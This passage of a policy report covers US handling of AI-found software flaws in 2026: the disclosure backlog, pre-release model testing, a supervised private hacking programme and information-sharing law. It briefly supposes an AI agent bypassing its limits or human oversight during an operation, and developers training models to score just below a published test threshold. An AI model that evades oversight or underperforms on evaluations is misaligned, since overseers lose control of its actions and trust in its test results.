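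Analysts then validate the report. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of Open Charge Alliance slides on how the Idaho National Laboratory supports CISA's disclosure work, describes the steps. Analysts check whether the flaw already has an entry in the public catalogue, search their old cases and open a new case. They put the researcher in touch with the maker and ask the maker to confirm the finding. If necessary, a laboratory assesses what the flaw would let an attacker do. The maker therefore normally hears about the flaw while analysts are still validating it. A validated report is more useful to an attacker than a raw one because analysts have already removed the false alarms.

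The team at the Software Engineering Institute that handles these cases cannot afford enough analysts, according to Moussouris. Cybersecurity Dive reported that without more funding, submissions could wait weeks or months for review. The institute plans to use automation and AI to rank submissions before review.

Once the component's maintainers have confirmed the flaw, the companies that build the component into their products need to know so that they can prepare updates. Dozens of people may then have the details, and if one of them leaks them, or one company publishes its fix too early, attackers can try the flaw against every product that contains the component. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, says that firms may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw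 that has no fix yet. If a company waits to report a flaw until its own patch is ready, the clearinghouse cannot warn the others in the meantime.

The maintainers then release a patch, which also shows attackers where to look. For example, if the new version checks the length of a message before copying it, an attacker can infer that the old version fails when a message is too long. The maintainers may leave the flaw out of their release notes, but they cannot hide the change in open-source code. Attackers once needed time and skill to turn a patch into an exploit, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that with AI they can now do it within minutes of learning about a flaw.

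Installing patches sooner after release is more useful than trying to keep them secret. In March the security firm Mandiant said that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, so attackers often had a working method before a fix existed.

The water utility is the last to get the fix. The company that made its pump program has to add the corrected component and send out an update. The utility then has to learn that the update matters and find a time to test and install it when it can do without remote control. A hospital has the same problem with a system that doctors use around the clock. By this time the flaw is public, and the sensitive information is which operators have not yet installed the patch. If a list of them leaked, criminals would know exactly where to attack.

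Some operators cannot install the patch because the update does not run on their equipment. They can still reduce the risk, for instance by disconnecting the pump program from the internet. In their third request, the members asked the government to help with such temporary measures and with patch testing, as well as with the patches themselves.

### The backlog in numbers

Anthropic has reported flaws to open-source maintainers faster than they can fix them. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, a commentary Moussouris wrote after the launch, gives an early count of 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid reports. That is about 6 percent, the same share that Jack Cable gave Congress for 22 May. The later figures in the table come from Anthropic's public dashboard, and the weekly averages are calculated over the 164 days between the two dates.

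| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | about 1,600 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Flaws without a known patch | about 1,500 | 4,458 | +126 |

At this pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. They would have to work more than six times as fast to stop it from growing. These figures are approximate averages over hundreds of projects, whose maintainers usually cannot fix one another's code.

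Removing duplicates would not stop the backlog from growing. If the clearinghouse found that a fifth of the new reports were duplicates or mistakes, about 119 a week would remain, and the backlog would grow by 96 a week.

Ranking the flaws by danger could achieve more. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 5 percent of them were dangerous. About seven new dangerous flaws would arrive each week, and some 220 would already be waiting. If maintainers fixed these first, they could keep up with the new ones and clear the old ones in about 15 weeks, even as the total backlog grew. Andersen made a similar point in August when he called for "ruthless prioritization". But the calculation holds only if someone can tell which 5 percent are dangerous and the right maintainers have time to fix them.

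### Why severity scores can mislead

Analysts usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it can do. They normally score each flaw separately, but attackers can chain several together, and the individual scores are a poor guide to how dangerous the chain is.

One flaw in the pump program might let an outsider read a small piece of the computer's memory. A second might let a logged-in user change a file that should be off limits. Each would get a moderate score, because reading a little memory does no direct damage and using the second flaw requires a password. But if the piece of memory contains the password, an outsider can use the two flaws together to take control of the pumps. A team that repaired only flaws with high scores would leave both in place.

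AI makes this weakness more serious. The members' letter mentions Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could chain flaws together, and lists such chains among the details officials should handle with care. CISA has advised organisations to automate their ranking wherever possible. Automation is hard to avoid with thousands of reports, but a program that sorts flaws by their individual scores will miss the same chains an analyst would, on a much larger scale.

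A clearinghouse could in principle find chains of flaws better than a single software maker. If the two flaws were in products from different companies, each company would see only its own flaw, while the clearinghouse would have both reports and could test the flaws together. But it would have to keep reports of minor flaws instead of setting them aside, and an intruder who stole the collection could also look for chains.

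Operators could not decide which patch to install first from a severity score alone, even a perfect one. Moussouris argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency need to install patches in different orders, because the same program may be essential to one and trivial to another. She says at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive on ranking updates depend on the organisation. A hospital would still have to judge what would happen if it took the affected system out of service, even if the clearinghouse had rated how dangerous the flaw is in general.

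### Is information the bottleneck?

Many specialists doubt that the government is addressing the right problem. "Bug identification was never the bottleneck. Process is," Moussouris writes. She likens a disclosure programme that lacks the internal capacity to handle reports to an organism with no digestive system. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Krell, a security practitioner, argues that coordination does not create the engineers or maintenance windows that repairs require. He says every security team he had worked with had more repairs than it could complete even before AI added to them.

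Krell's best evidence is that federal agencies are missing the mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists more than 1,600 that attackers are known to have used. These agencies know which flaws to fix, so a lack of information cannot be the main reason for the delay.

There is less agreement about validation. Lorenc called the concern about false reports "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris thinks people still do most validation, and notes that even Anthropic relies on them. Both may be right, since a large company can afford the staff and tools to check its own findings, while a volunteer maintainer has to deal with whatever reports arrive.

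The case for the clearinghouse is stronger at the start and end of the process. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt told Infosecurity Magazine that duplicate scanning takes time analysts could spend on repairs. Moussouris thinks the clearinghouse will reduce duplication only among participants, because researchers elsewhere will continue to scan whatever they like. She thinks a more realistic gain is stopping government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

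Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects shared information to be particularly valuable to local governments and other small operators that cannot investigate new flaws themselves. Lorenc also thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Officials know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, and could use that knowledge to help a water utility choose between two urgent patches.

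The disagreement is partly about whose bottleneck to address. A small utility may need clear and timely warnings, while the volunteer who maintains the faulty component already has more warnings than he or she can handle and needs time, money or another engineer. Moussouris wants governments to fund such maintainers and to consider making commercial software companies liable for flaws in their products. The June order provides for neither, although it directs officials to look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect flaws.

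## What operational help do governments ask for beyond information?

Besides information, governments ask companies for four kinds of practical help. They want to test powerful AI models before release, and they want developers to give vetted defenders early access to those models. They want companies to help hospitals, water utilities and other operators with small security teams find and install fixes. They also want help disrupting attackers. In August 2026, the US government announced a programme in which private companies would hack foreign criminals under federal supervision.

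In the United States, companies can refuse all four requests, but the risks of accepting differ widely. A developer could lose a trade secret by handing over an unreleased model, and a company could face prosecution for breaking into the wrong server.

### Testing models before release

The White House order of June 2026 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. If a model passes a threshold, the NSA director can designate it a "covered frontier model" after consulting ONCD, CISA and others. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning companies chosen for early access.

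The 30 days therefore come before the release to vetted companies, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software makers on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. Officials could have it from 1 September. If the model was ready by then, the banks would lose a month of using it to look for flaws. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

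Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, points out gaps in these terms. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", which the test is supposed to measure, and officials have to share results only "as appropriate". A developer might learn that its model qualifies without learning why, which would make the decision hard to challenge. Officials also have no deadline for replying. The firm considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, so designation could also have commercial consequences.

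The firm also warns would-be trusted partners that officials may ask them to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A bank seeking early access, for example, might have to describe the systems it wants to protect. Some companies were uncomfortable giving ONCD that kind of detail in April, but this time they would get something specific in return.

On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the framework on time. According to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), the administration did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials met AI companies at the White House the next day to discuss the framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July.

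Only the participating companies, which include Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as well as those three, are to see the details, according to an article quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow there, objected that the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good or know who helped shape the framework.

Officials have good reasons to keep the test secret, since developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold and the questions might teach attackers something. These reasons do not apply to the rules on who may use a submitted model, how long officials may keep it and what happens if it leaks. Publishing those rules would let smaller developers know what they would be agreeing to.

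Developers also have to consider what might happen if they decline to submit a model for testing. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. Officials separately asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Gioino does not connect either step with a refusal, but both show that the government can restrict a model outside the voluntary framework. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration what standards and legal authority it was using and how a company could contest a decision.

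### Early access for defenders

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. Under the June order, developers can instead work with the government to select trusted partners. Officials may know of a supplier that a developer could easily overlook, such as an obscure company whose software runs in hundreds of water plants. Officials would also gain influence over which companies get a valuable tool before their competitors, and the order sets no criteria for choosing those companies.

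In April, OpenAI published a cyber defence plan to give "trusted actors across society" wider access to defensive tools while keeping "visibility and control" over how they use its models. These aims conflict to some extent. Each additional organisation with access adds a risk that someone will steal a password or misuse the model, but limiting access to a few large companies leaves out the small suppliers and utilities that have the most trouble defending themselves.

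In late September, Cairncross, then national cyber director, told a telecommunications industry event that work to deploy models across infrastructure sectors "as quickly as possible" was going well (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). Jonathan Spalter, head of the trade group USTelecom, said AI models in critical infrastructure had become far more effective within six months. Starks reports no figures from either man on how many operators had access or how many flaws those operators had fixed.

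Cairncross also advised chief executives to find out which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) were running in their own and their suppliers' systems, who had authorised each agent, and what it could access. An agent that searches a power company's network for flaws may need broad access to that network, and an attacker who took control of the agent would have the same access.

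### Help for operators with few staff

A list of flaws is of little use to a rural hospital that has nobody to fix them. Under the June order, CISA helps such operators obtain security tools, which can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Wilson Sonsini notes that these operators could therefore get the most advanced AI through the government.

Most small operators would need people as well as tools, because someone has to test and install each patch and then check that it fixed the flaw. Security firms have engineers who can do this, but an operator such as a hospital needs money to pay them and an agreement on who is responsible if the work causes an outage.

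Some systems are so old that their makers no longer issue patches. Cairncross wanted to create incentives to replace them. AI can find flaws in these systems, but operators still have to isolate or replace them.

CISA would normally organise much of this help. But according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the agency has lost a third of its workforce under the Trump administration, which also pushed out almost all of its senior career officials. Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, wondered whether the agency still had the capacity to build programmes that were "operationally effective rather than simply administratively complete". IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) suggests that CISA may have to use AI tools for work that people would usually do, including evaluating frontier models.

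Two former officials had raised similar concerns before Trump signed the order, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said CISA would usually tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but now lacked the "bench strength" to do so. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, wanted the agency to work with AI developers, software makers and operators to fix the most serious flaws.

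### The October task force

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a new body to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Its name reflects an order he had signed five days earlier to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Around the same time, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

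*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported the day after the announcement that CISA had no visible part in the task force. Four weeks later, the agency was still missing from public discussions of the group. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

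The experts' concern is plausible because CISA already has working relationships that a new group would have to build. It sponsors the platform through which people report flaws, and the June order makes it responsible for helping small operators get security tools. If CISA and the task force approached water utilities separately, the utilities might not know whose advice to follow. A White House body could be better at settling disputes between agencies, which CISA has little power to do. CISA is absent from the public announcements, but it may be advising the task force privately.

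### What the private hacking programme permits

In March 2026, National Cyber Director Cairncross did not envision companies carrying out offensive hacking (Nextgov/FCW, *National cyber director doesn't envision industry doing offensive hacking*, 2026). He wanted them to "illuminate the battlefield" by sharing what they saw so that the government could respond (quoted in CyberScoop). But on 12 August, Trump signed a memorandum that gives companies a much more active role. In September, Cairncross defended the private-sector hacking programme as a way for businesses to help deter cybercrime, which he said would benefit all Americans (Geller, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, 2026).

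The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation", a company secretly enters a computer system without the owner's permission to collect information, such as a criminal group's messages. In a "cyber effects operation", it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or the data on them, for example by wiping the group's servers.

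The targets must be foreign groups that commit cybercrime against the US government, Americans or US interests. A group cannot be targeted if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or is wholly directed by one. Officials are to assume that a group has no such connection unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) suggests that this presumption may reflect a wish to disrupt groups that attack on a government's behalf but whose links to it are hard to prove.

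Suppose a foreign gang locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom. Under the memorandum, a response could proceed as follows:

1. The hospital makes a commercial agreement with a participating company and tells it what it knows about the attack. The company must disclose the agreement to the National Coordination Center (NCC), the federal body that runs the programme.
2. The company identifies a server that the gang uses and proposes an operation against it to the NCC.
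3. Officials check that the target is eligible and that the operation would not interfere with the work of other agencies, such as the State Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence services. If the operation involves an American, they must first obtain any court order or other authorisation that the law requires.
4. The programme has two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They review the proposal, consult each other and must approve it in writing before the company may act.
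5. The company carries out the operation on the government's behalf and under its supervision.
6. If the company discovers that the server is in the United States, or that it has otherwise gone beyond what the directors approved, it must stop, limit what it keeps of the data it collected and notify the NCC immediately.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the memorandum does not state whether anyone else may approve such an operation.

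Participating companies must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments. The department may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks the contract. The programme does not appear to allow "hack back", in which a victim breaks into an attacker's systems on its own initiative, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2026). Cooper and Chertoff expect most participants to be defence and intelligence contractors or small firms that specialise in offensive hacking. Other companies may prefer to supply information about their attackers.

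### Who is liable if an operation goes wrong?

The memorandum does not promise to cover companies' legal costs or any damages. It requires the programme to comply with the federal anti-hacking law, which makes an exception for the lawfully authorised activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The close supervision is probably intended to bring the companies within this exception. Cooper and Chertoff, lawyers at Jenner & Block, say a company's legal position would be uncertain.

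| Source of risk | Would the company be protected? |
|---|---|
| Federal anti-hacking law | Perhaps. No court has squarely decided whether the exception covers companies that work for an agency. |
| State criminal law | Unclear. Federal officers have some immunity, but it may not extend to private companies. |
| Lawsuits in US courts | Possibly for acts that the government ordered or authorised, but not for anything beyond them. |
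| Foreign law | The memorandum does not address it. A company could break the law of the country where a server is located. |
| Insurance | The memorandum does not address it. An insurer might not cover losses from such operations. |

A company would therefore bear much of the risk if it went beyond its instructions, and could not be certain of protection even if it followed them. Contract terms such as an indemnity could reduce this uncertainty. The departments had until 11 October to agree on operating procedures, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg advised companies to wait for these and study them. Four days after the deadline, the government was moving to staff the programme's leadership but had not settled how to pay or protect participating firms, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

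Federal law generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, so Cooper and Chertoff expect the government to address compensation when it invites companies to apply.

### Critics of the programme

In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives at companies able to act on a large scale will accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks. If Bailey is right, the programme would have to rely on smaller contractors. That would weaken the case for it, since the memorandum justifies private involvement partly by the "scale, speed, and capacity" of American industry.

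Other critics worry about retaliation. The law firm Steptoe warns that criminals could attack participating companies, and that foreign states that work with those criminals could step up their own campaigns. In March, Senator Ron Wyden criticised the administration's broader plans for government hacking on similar grounds. IBTimes UK's *'Hack Back'* quotes him as saying the plans would invite retaliation against rural hospitals, local governments and companies that "don't stand a chance against nation-state hackers". Unlike contractors, who can weigh that risk against their fee, rural hospitals have no say in it.

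Companies that hack back under federal control should be less likely to hit an innocent target than companies acting independently, because officials can compare a company's evidence with their own. Federal control may also make retaliation more likely, because a foreign government could reasonably treat an approved operation as an act of the United States, even if a private employee carried it out.

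### Does the programme address AI-enabled attacks?

The memorandum covers AI-enabled attacks only indirectly. It never mentions AI, and whether a group can be targeted depends on who it is and whom it attacks, not on the tools it uses. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists ransomware, phishing, business email fraud and impersonation scams among the crimes the memorandum could cover. Criminals now use AI for some of these, but all of them existed before criminals began using AI.

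The criminals in Google's May report, who had planned to use an AI-built exploit on a large scale, could be eligible targets if they are foreign. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 is a harder case. State support alone does not exclude a group, so officials would have to decide whether clear intelligence showed that this one was part of the government or wholly directed by it.

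A company that disabled a gang's servers or deleted its stolen passwords might delay attacks on thousands of victims. But even a successful operation would do little about the problem that became urgent in the spring. The victims' software would still have its flaws, and a gang that used a freely downloadable AI model could install it on another machine.

AI could also make the operations riskier for the companies. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an AI agent that bypassed its limits or human oversight would be acting outside government supervision. The company could then lose the protection that supervision is supposed to provide.

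### The companies' open letter

On 27 August, 15 days after Trump signed the memorandum, more than 100 companies and other organisations published an open letter on AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Visa, Mastercard and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks (Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). They believed defenders had limited time to prepare before attacks became "far more widespread and sophisticated". The number of signatories later passed 150, according to TechInformed.

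The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks governments to:

- pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money;
- expand trusted access programmes faster, especially for companies that supply critical infrastructure;
- give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive AI, authorised security testing and practical support;
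- share useful threat intelligence through existing channels, and coordinate responses to attacks at home and abroad;
- "impose costs on attackers".

These requests overlap with much of what the US government asks of companies, including wider trusted access and more help for small operators. The last request is compatible with the hacking programme but could equally mean arrests or sanctions. The letter does not endorse the programme, and it makes no request about government testing of models before release, the part of the June order that affects AI developers most directly.

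The clearest difference is that the signatories want governments to fund cyber defence, whereas the June order relies on existing grants. Several signatories sell AI models or security services, so they could profit from the spending they recommend. That is a reason to ask what the signatories would contribute themselves. The recommendation may still be right, because the operators who most need help are often the least able to pay.

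The letter calls on AI developers to provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical support, particularly to operators with few resources. Developers should also make AI agents traceable, report flaws privately and share threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers. Security companies should continuously test their defences against frontier models and help operators install tools and verify fixes. Every organisation, including the signatories, should treat cyber defence as urgent and repair its most dangerous weaknesses first.

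These are recommendations, not binding promises. The letter sets no deadlines, pledges no specific sum and assigns no task to a named company. By contrast, Anthropic gave a figure for its own contribution when it launched Project Glasswing in April. A statement that more than 100 organisations could sign perhaps had to be general, but each signatory could have added its own commitment.

The signatories suggest that security companies should measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. The letter does not commit any of them to publishing those figures.

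## What does US law protect when a company shares, and what does it leave exposed?

The 2015 Act protects companies that share technical facts about attacks and software flaws. Officials must keep those facts out of public records and may not use them to penalise a company's lawful conduct. If the company reports them through the right channel, nobody can successfully sue it for doing so. The Act mostly does not cover descriptions of the company's own essential systems, although a 2002 law can. The 2015 Act's protections currently run only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

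### What counts as shareable information

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and nothing else. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" certain features of a threat or flaw. The exact wording is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), part of the official collection of federal statutes. In plainer terms, an indicator can describe:

- suspicious probing of a system for weak points;
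- a flaw, or unusual activity that seems to reveal one;
- a way to exploit a flaw or get past a security control;
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, such as a phishing email;
- an attacker's remote control of someone else's system;
- the harm an incident has caused or could cause, including what the attacker stole;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure.

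US law defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the system or the data on it. An action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service does not count, which causes difficulty for AI developers.

A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or flaw. The term excludes tools that damage another organisation's system or break into it without consent, so the Act does not protect hacking back.

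The word "necessary" in the definition of an indicator excludes many kinds of sensitive business and personal information, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). A company may share malicious code extracted from an infected computer, but sharing the entire hard drive or network logs in bulk would probably go too far. Background information can qualify if a reader needs it to understand the threat. For example, an account of how a control system normally runs may show what an intruder changed.

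The company must also share for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its data. In the departments' example, attackers have compromised a software supplier. A researcher who names the supplier so that its customers can check their networks has such a purpose, but a competitor who names it to win business does not. The departments' guidance does not have the force of law, so a court could read the Act differently.

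### Permission to monitor and share

For cybersecurity purposes, a private company may monitor its own systems and those of any organisation that agrees in writing. It may share indicators and defensive measures with other companies and with the federal government. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* grants these permissions "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a company can share an indicator even where a federal or state privacy law would otherwise forbid it. The permission does not cover sharing with foreign governments, though that may be lawful on other grounds.

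The Act does not require anyone to share, and a company that receives a warning takes on no new legal duty to act on it.

Companies that share must protect the information against unauthorised access. Before they send an indicator, they must check it for personal information, by hand or with software. They must remove anything they know identifies a specific person and is not directly related to the threat. If a bank shares a phishing email, for instance, it can leave in the attacker's address but would normally have to delete the names of the customers who received it.

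A company does not lose protection for sharing a name it failed to notice, because the test is what it knew at the time. If it knowingly leaves in personal details unrelated to the threat, it loses all of the Act's protections for that disclosure. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice consider medical records, personnel files and financial records unlikely to relate directly to a threat. They also advise particular care with the content of users' messages, which matters for AI developers because their logs consist largely of what users typed.

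### Protection from lawsuits, and the channel it requires

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) provides that "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private company for monitoring or sharing that follows the Act's rules. A court must promptly dismiss any such case. Publicly owned utilities get the same protection, but other state and local bodies do not.

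The protection covers only the act of sharing. If a billing company reports a break-in to CISA, a patient whose records it held cannot sue over the report but can still sue over carelessness that let the attacker in.

Companies can share with one another by any route, including the information sharing centres that many industries run. To get liability protection for sharing with the federal government, they normally have to use the channel that the Department of Homeland Security operates through CISA. They can connect to CISA's automated system, fill in a web form, send an email or use one of the agency's portals. They don't need to use any special wording.

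The U.S. Code allows two exceptions. Once a company has reported an indicator, it can discuss it with another agency to describe the threat or develop a defence. A regulated company can also communicate directly with its federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat.

Liability protection can depend on which agency a company tells first. A company that tells CISA about an attack and then discusses it with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can have liability protection for both disclosures. If it first reports to another agency outside these exceptions, it does not gain liability protection for that report, even if the agency forwards it to Homeland Security at once. This need not deter companies from reporting crimes, since other laws already protect those that do, and the departments say such reports generally do not raise liability issues.

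A company without liability protection still has the Act's general permission to share. If sued, it could argue that this permission defeats the claim, but it would have no right to a prompt dismissal. The argument might be weaker against a customer suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement, because the permission overrides conflicting law, and it is less clear that a private contract counts as law.

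### Competitors, public records and privilege

Competing companies may exchange threat indicators and defensive measures, or help each other investigate an attack, without violating antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, so the exemption mainly gives companies more certainty. It does not allow them to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists.

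Officials must withhold indicators and defensive measures from anyone who requests them under federal or state public records laws. A company can also designate what it shares as its proprietary information.

Sharing with the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Suppose a company's lawyers commission a confidential study of a break-in, and the company sends CISA the study's findings on the attacker's methods. An opponent in a later lawsuit cannot argue that the company gave up privilege by sharing them.

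### What officials may do with the information

The Act lists the purposes for which federal officials may keep, use or disclose what they receive, and forbids all others. They may use it:

- to protect systems and data, or to identify a flaw, a threat or its source;
- to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm;
- to respond to a serious threat to a child, including through prosecution;
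- to investigate and prosecute hacking, fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets, as well as crimes arising from the specific threats above.

The list makes no exception for the company that shared the information. If its report showed that one of its own employees had broken into a rival's network, prosecutors could use the report. Another clause of the U.S. Code allows disclosure in criminal prosecutions, so details a company shared in confidence could reach a defendant.

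Regulators face tighter limits. Federal, state and local governments may not use shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or anything it does under mandatory standards, including through enforcement actions. However, regulators with authority over cybersecurity may use the information when they develop or apply rules for computer systems. For example, if ten banks reported that attackers had exploited the same flaw, a banking regulator could use the reports to write a new security rule.

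The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice read this as a general ban on using shared indicators in enforcement actions. The statute's wording is a little narrower. It refers to "lawful" activities, so a regulator that suspected a violation might argue that the ban did not apply. A regulator can also demand the same facts through its ordinary powers. Companies must still file any incident reports that other laws require, and a submission through CISA's automated system does not normally count as one.

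Companies can attach conditions to an indicator, but the Act requires only non-federal recipients to obey them. A software maker could bar another company from passing on the details of a flaw. To bind a federal agency more tightly than the statutory list does, it would need a separate agreement.

### An address, a flaw and a list

An internet address that an attacker used is the easiest case. The departments' examples of indicators include the address of a computer that seems to be testing whether a company has installed a recent patch, and the addresses from which attackers are flooding a newspaper's website. A security firm can share an address even if it turns out to belong to an innocent small business whose computers the attacker has taken over, and can name the business if that is necessary to describe how the attacker operates. If the firm uses CISA's channel, it gets liability protection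 and all the safeguards on disclosure, privilege and government use.

An unpatched flaw gets the same protections. The statute defines a flaw as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A flaw qualifies even if nobody has exploited it, and whether a person or an AI model found it. An exploit that proves the flaw is real also qualifies, as a method of exploiting the flaw, and a temporary fix would qualify as a defensive measure.

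The rest of the file may not qualify. To understand the OpenBSD flaw, for example, officials would hardly need a record of every run in Anthropic's search for it. A list of customers who use the faulty product may not qualify either, unless CISA needs it to warn them.

A list of systems that a company cannot operate without is not an indicator, because it describes the company rather than a threat or a flaw. It gets none of the Act's protections, even if the company sends it to CISA. But a realistic answer to the White House's questions in April would have contained more than a bare list. A water utility might have written:

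1. that it cannot run its pumps without a particular control program;
2. that a firewall separates this program from the office network;
3. that the firewall has a flaw its maker has not yet fixed.

The flaw is an indicator. The firewall is arguably a defensive measure, since the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give a device that limits access to a company's computers as a simple example. The utility's dependence on the control program is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. If attackers had already entered that program, some of that information might be needed to explain the attack, but the utility could not rely on this in advance.

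A company would therefore do better to separate its answers. It could send the flaw to CISA under the 2015 Act and seek other protection for the list. Public records law has a general exemption for confidential business information, but an agency has to decide whether a document qualifies, and the exemption does not stop regulators from using the document.

### Does it matter which office receives the information?

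The recipient does not change what counts as an indicator. It mainly affects whether the company has liability protection, as the table shows.

| Recipient | Attacker's address or unpatched flaw | List of essential systems |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, through its designated channel | All protections | None under the 2015 Act, but the 2002 Act may apply |
| ONCD | All except liability protection, unless the company is discussing an indicator it has already reported | None |
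| Clearinghouse, through VINCE | Probably all protections | None under the 2015 Act |
| Treasury, directly | As for ONCD, with a possible exception for banks that it regulates | None |
| NSA | As for ONCD | None |

These answers follow the departments' guidance, under which every protection except the one from liability applies to sharing with any federal recipient. The statute is less clear. It makes Homeland Security's channel "the process" by which the government receives indicators under the Act by email, web form or automated feed, apart from the two exceptions. A litigant could argue that an email to another office is therefore not sharing under the Act. The departments reject that reading in their guidance, but the guidance cannot bind a court.

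#### ONCD

In April, ONCD asked companies to reply to it rather than to CISA. A company that described a new flaw in its reply would have lacked liability protection for that disclosure unless it had already reported the flaw to CISA, for which a short email would have been enough. Under the 2015 Act, it made no difference whether a company sent its list of essential systems to ONCD or to CISA.

#### The clearinghouse

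The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon jointly manage the clearinghouse (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*), so it is harder to tell which legal protections apply to it. As of 29 July, the administration had not yet explained which confidentiality protections would cover the flaws that companies submit, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates.

Reports normally arrive through VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University hosts. If VINCE counts as one of CISA's channels, a company that uses it has liability protection. If it counts instead as the university's website, the company is probably sharing with another private organisation, which the Act also protects. A company that emails a report of the same flaw to a Treasury official can make neither argument.

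Banks are a partial exception. A bank can have liability protection when it contacts its regulator about a cybersecurity threat, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury. But it is unclear whether this protection would cover contact with Treasury staff who work for the clearinghouse and do not supervise banks. A flaw that nobody has tried to exploit also may not be a "threat" under the statute, even though it is an indicator.

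President Trump could remove much of this uncertainty. The Act lets the president designate a second channel with the same protections, after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice and explaining why it is necessary. The agency running it must be on a list in the U.S. Code that includes the Treasury but not ONCD. The order that created the clearinghouse does not designate a second channel.

#### The NSA

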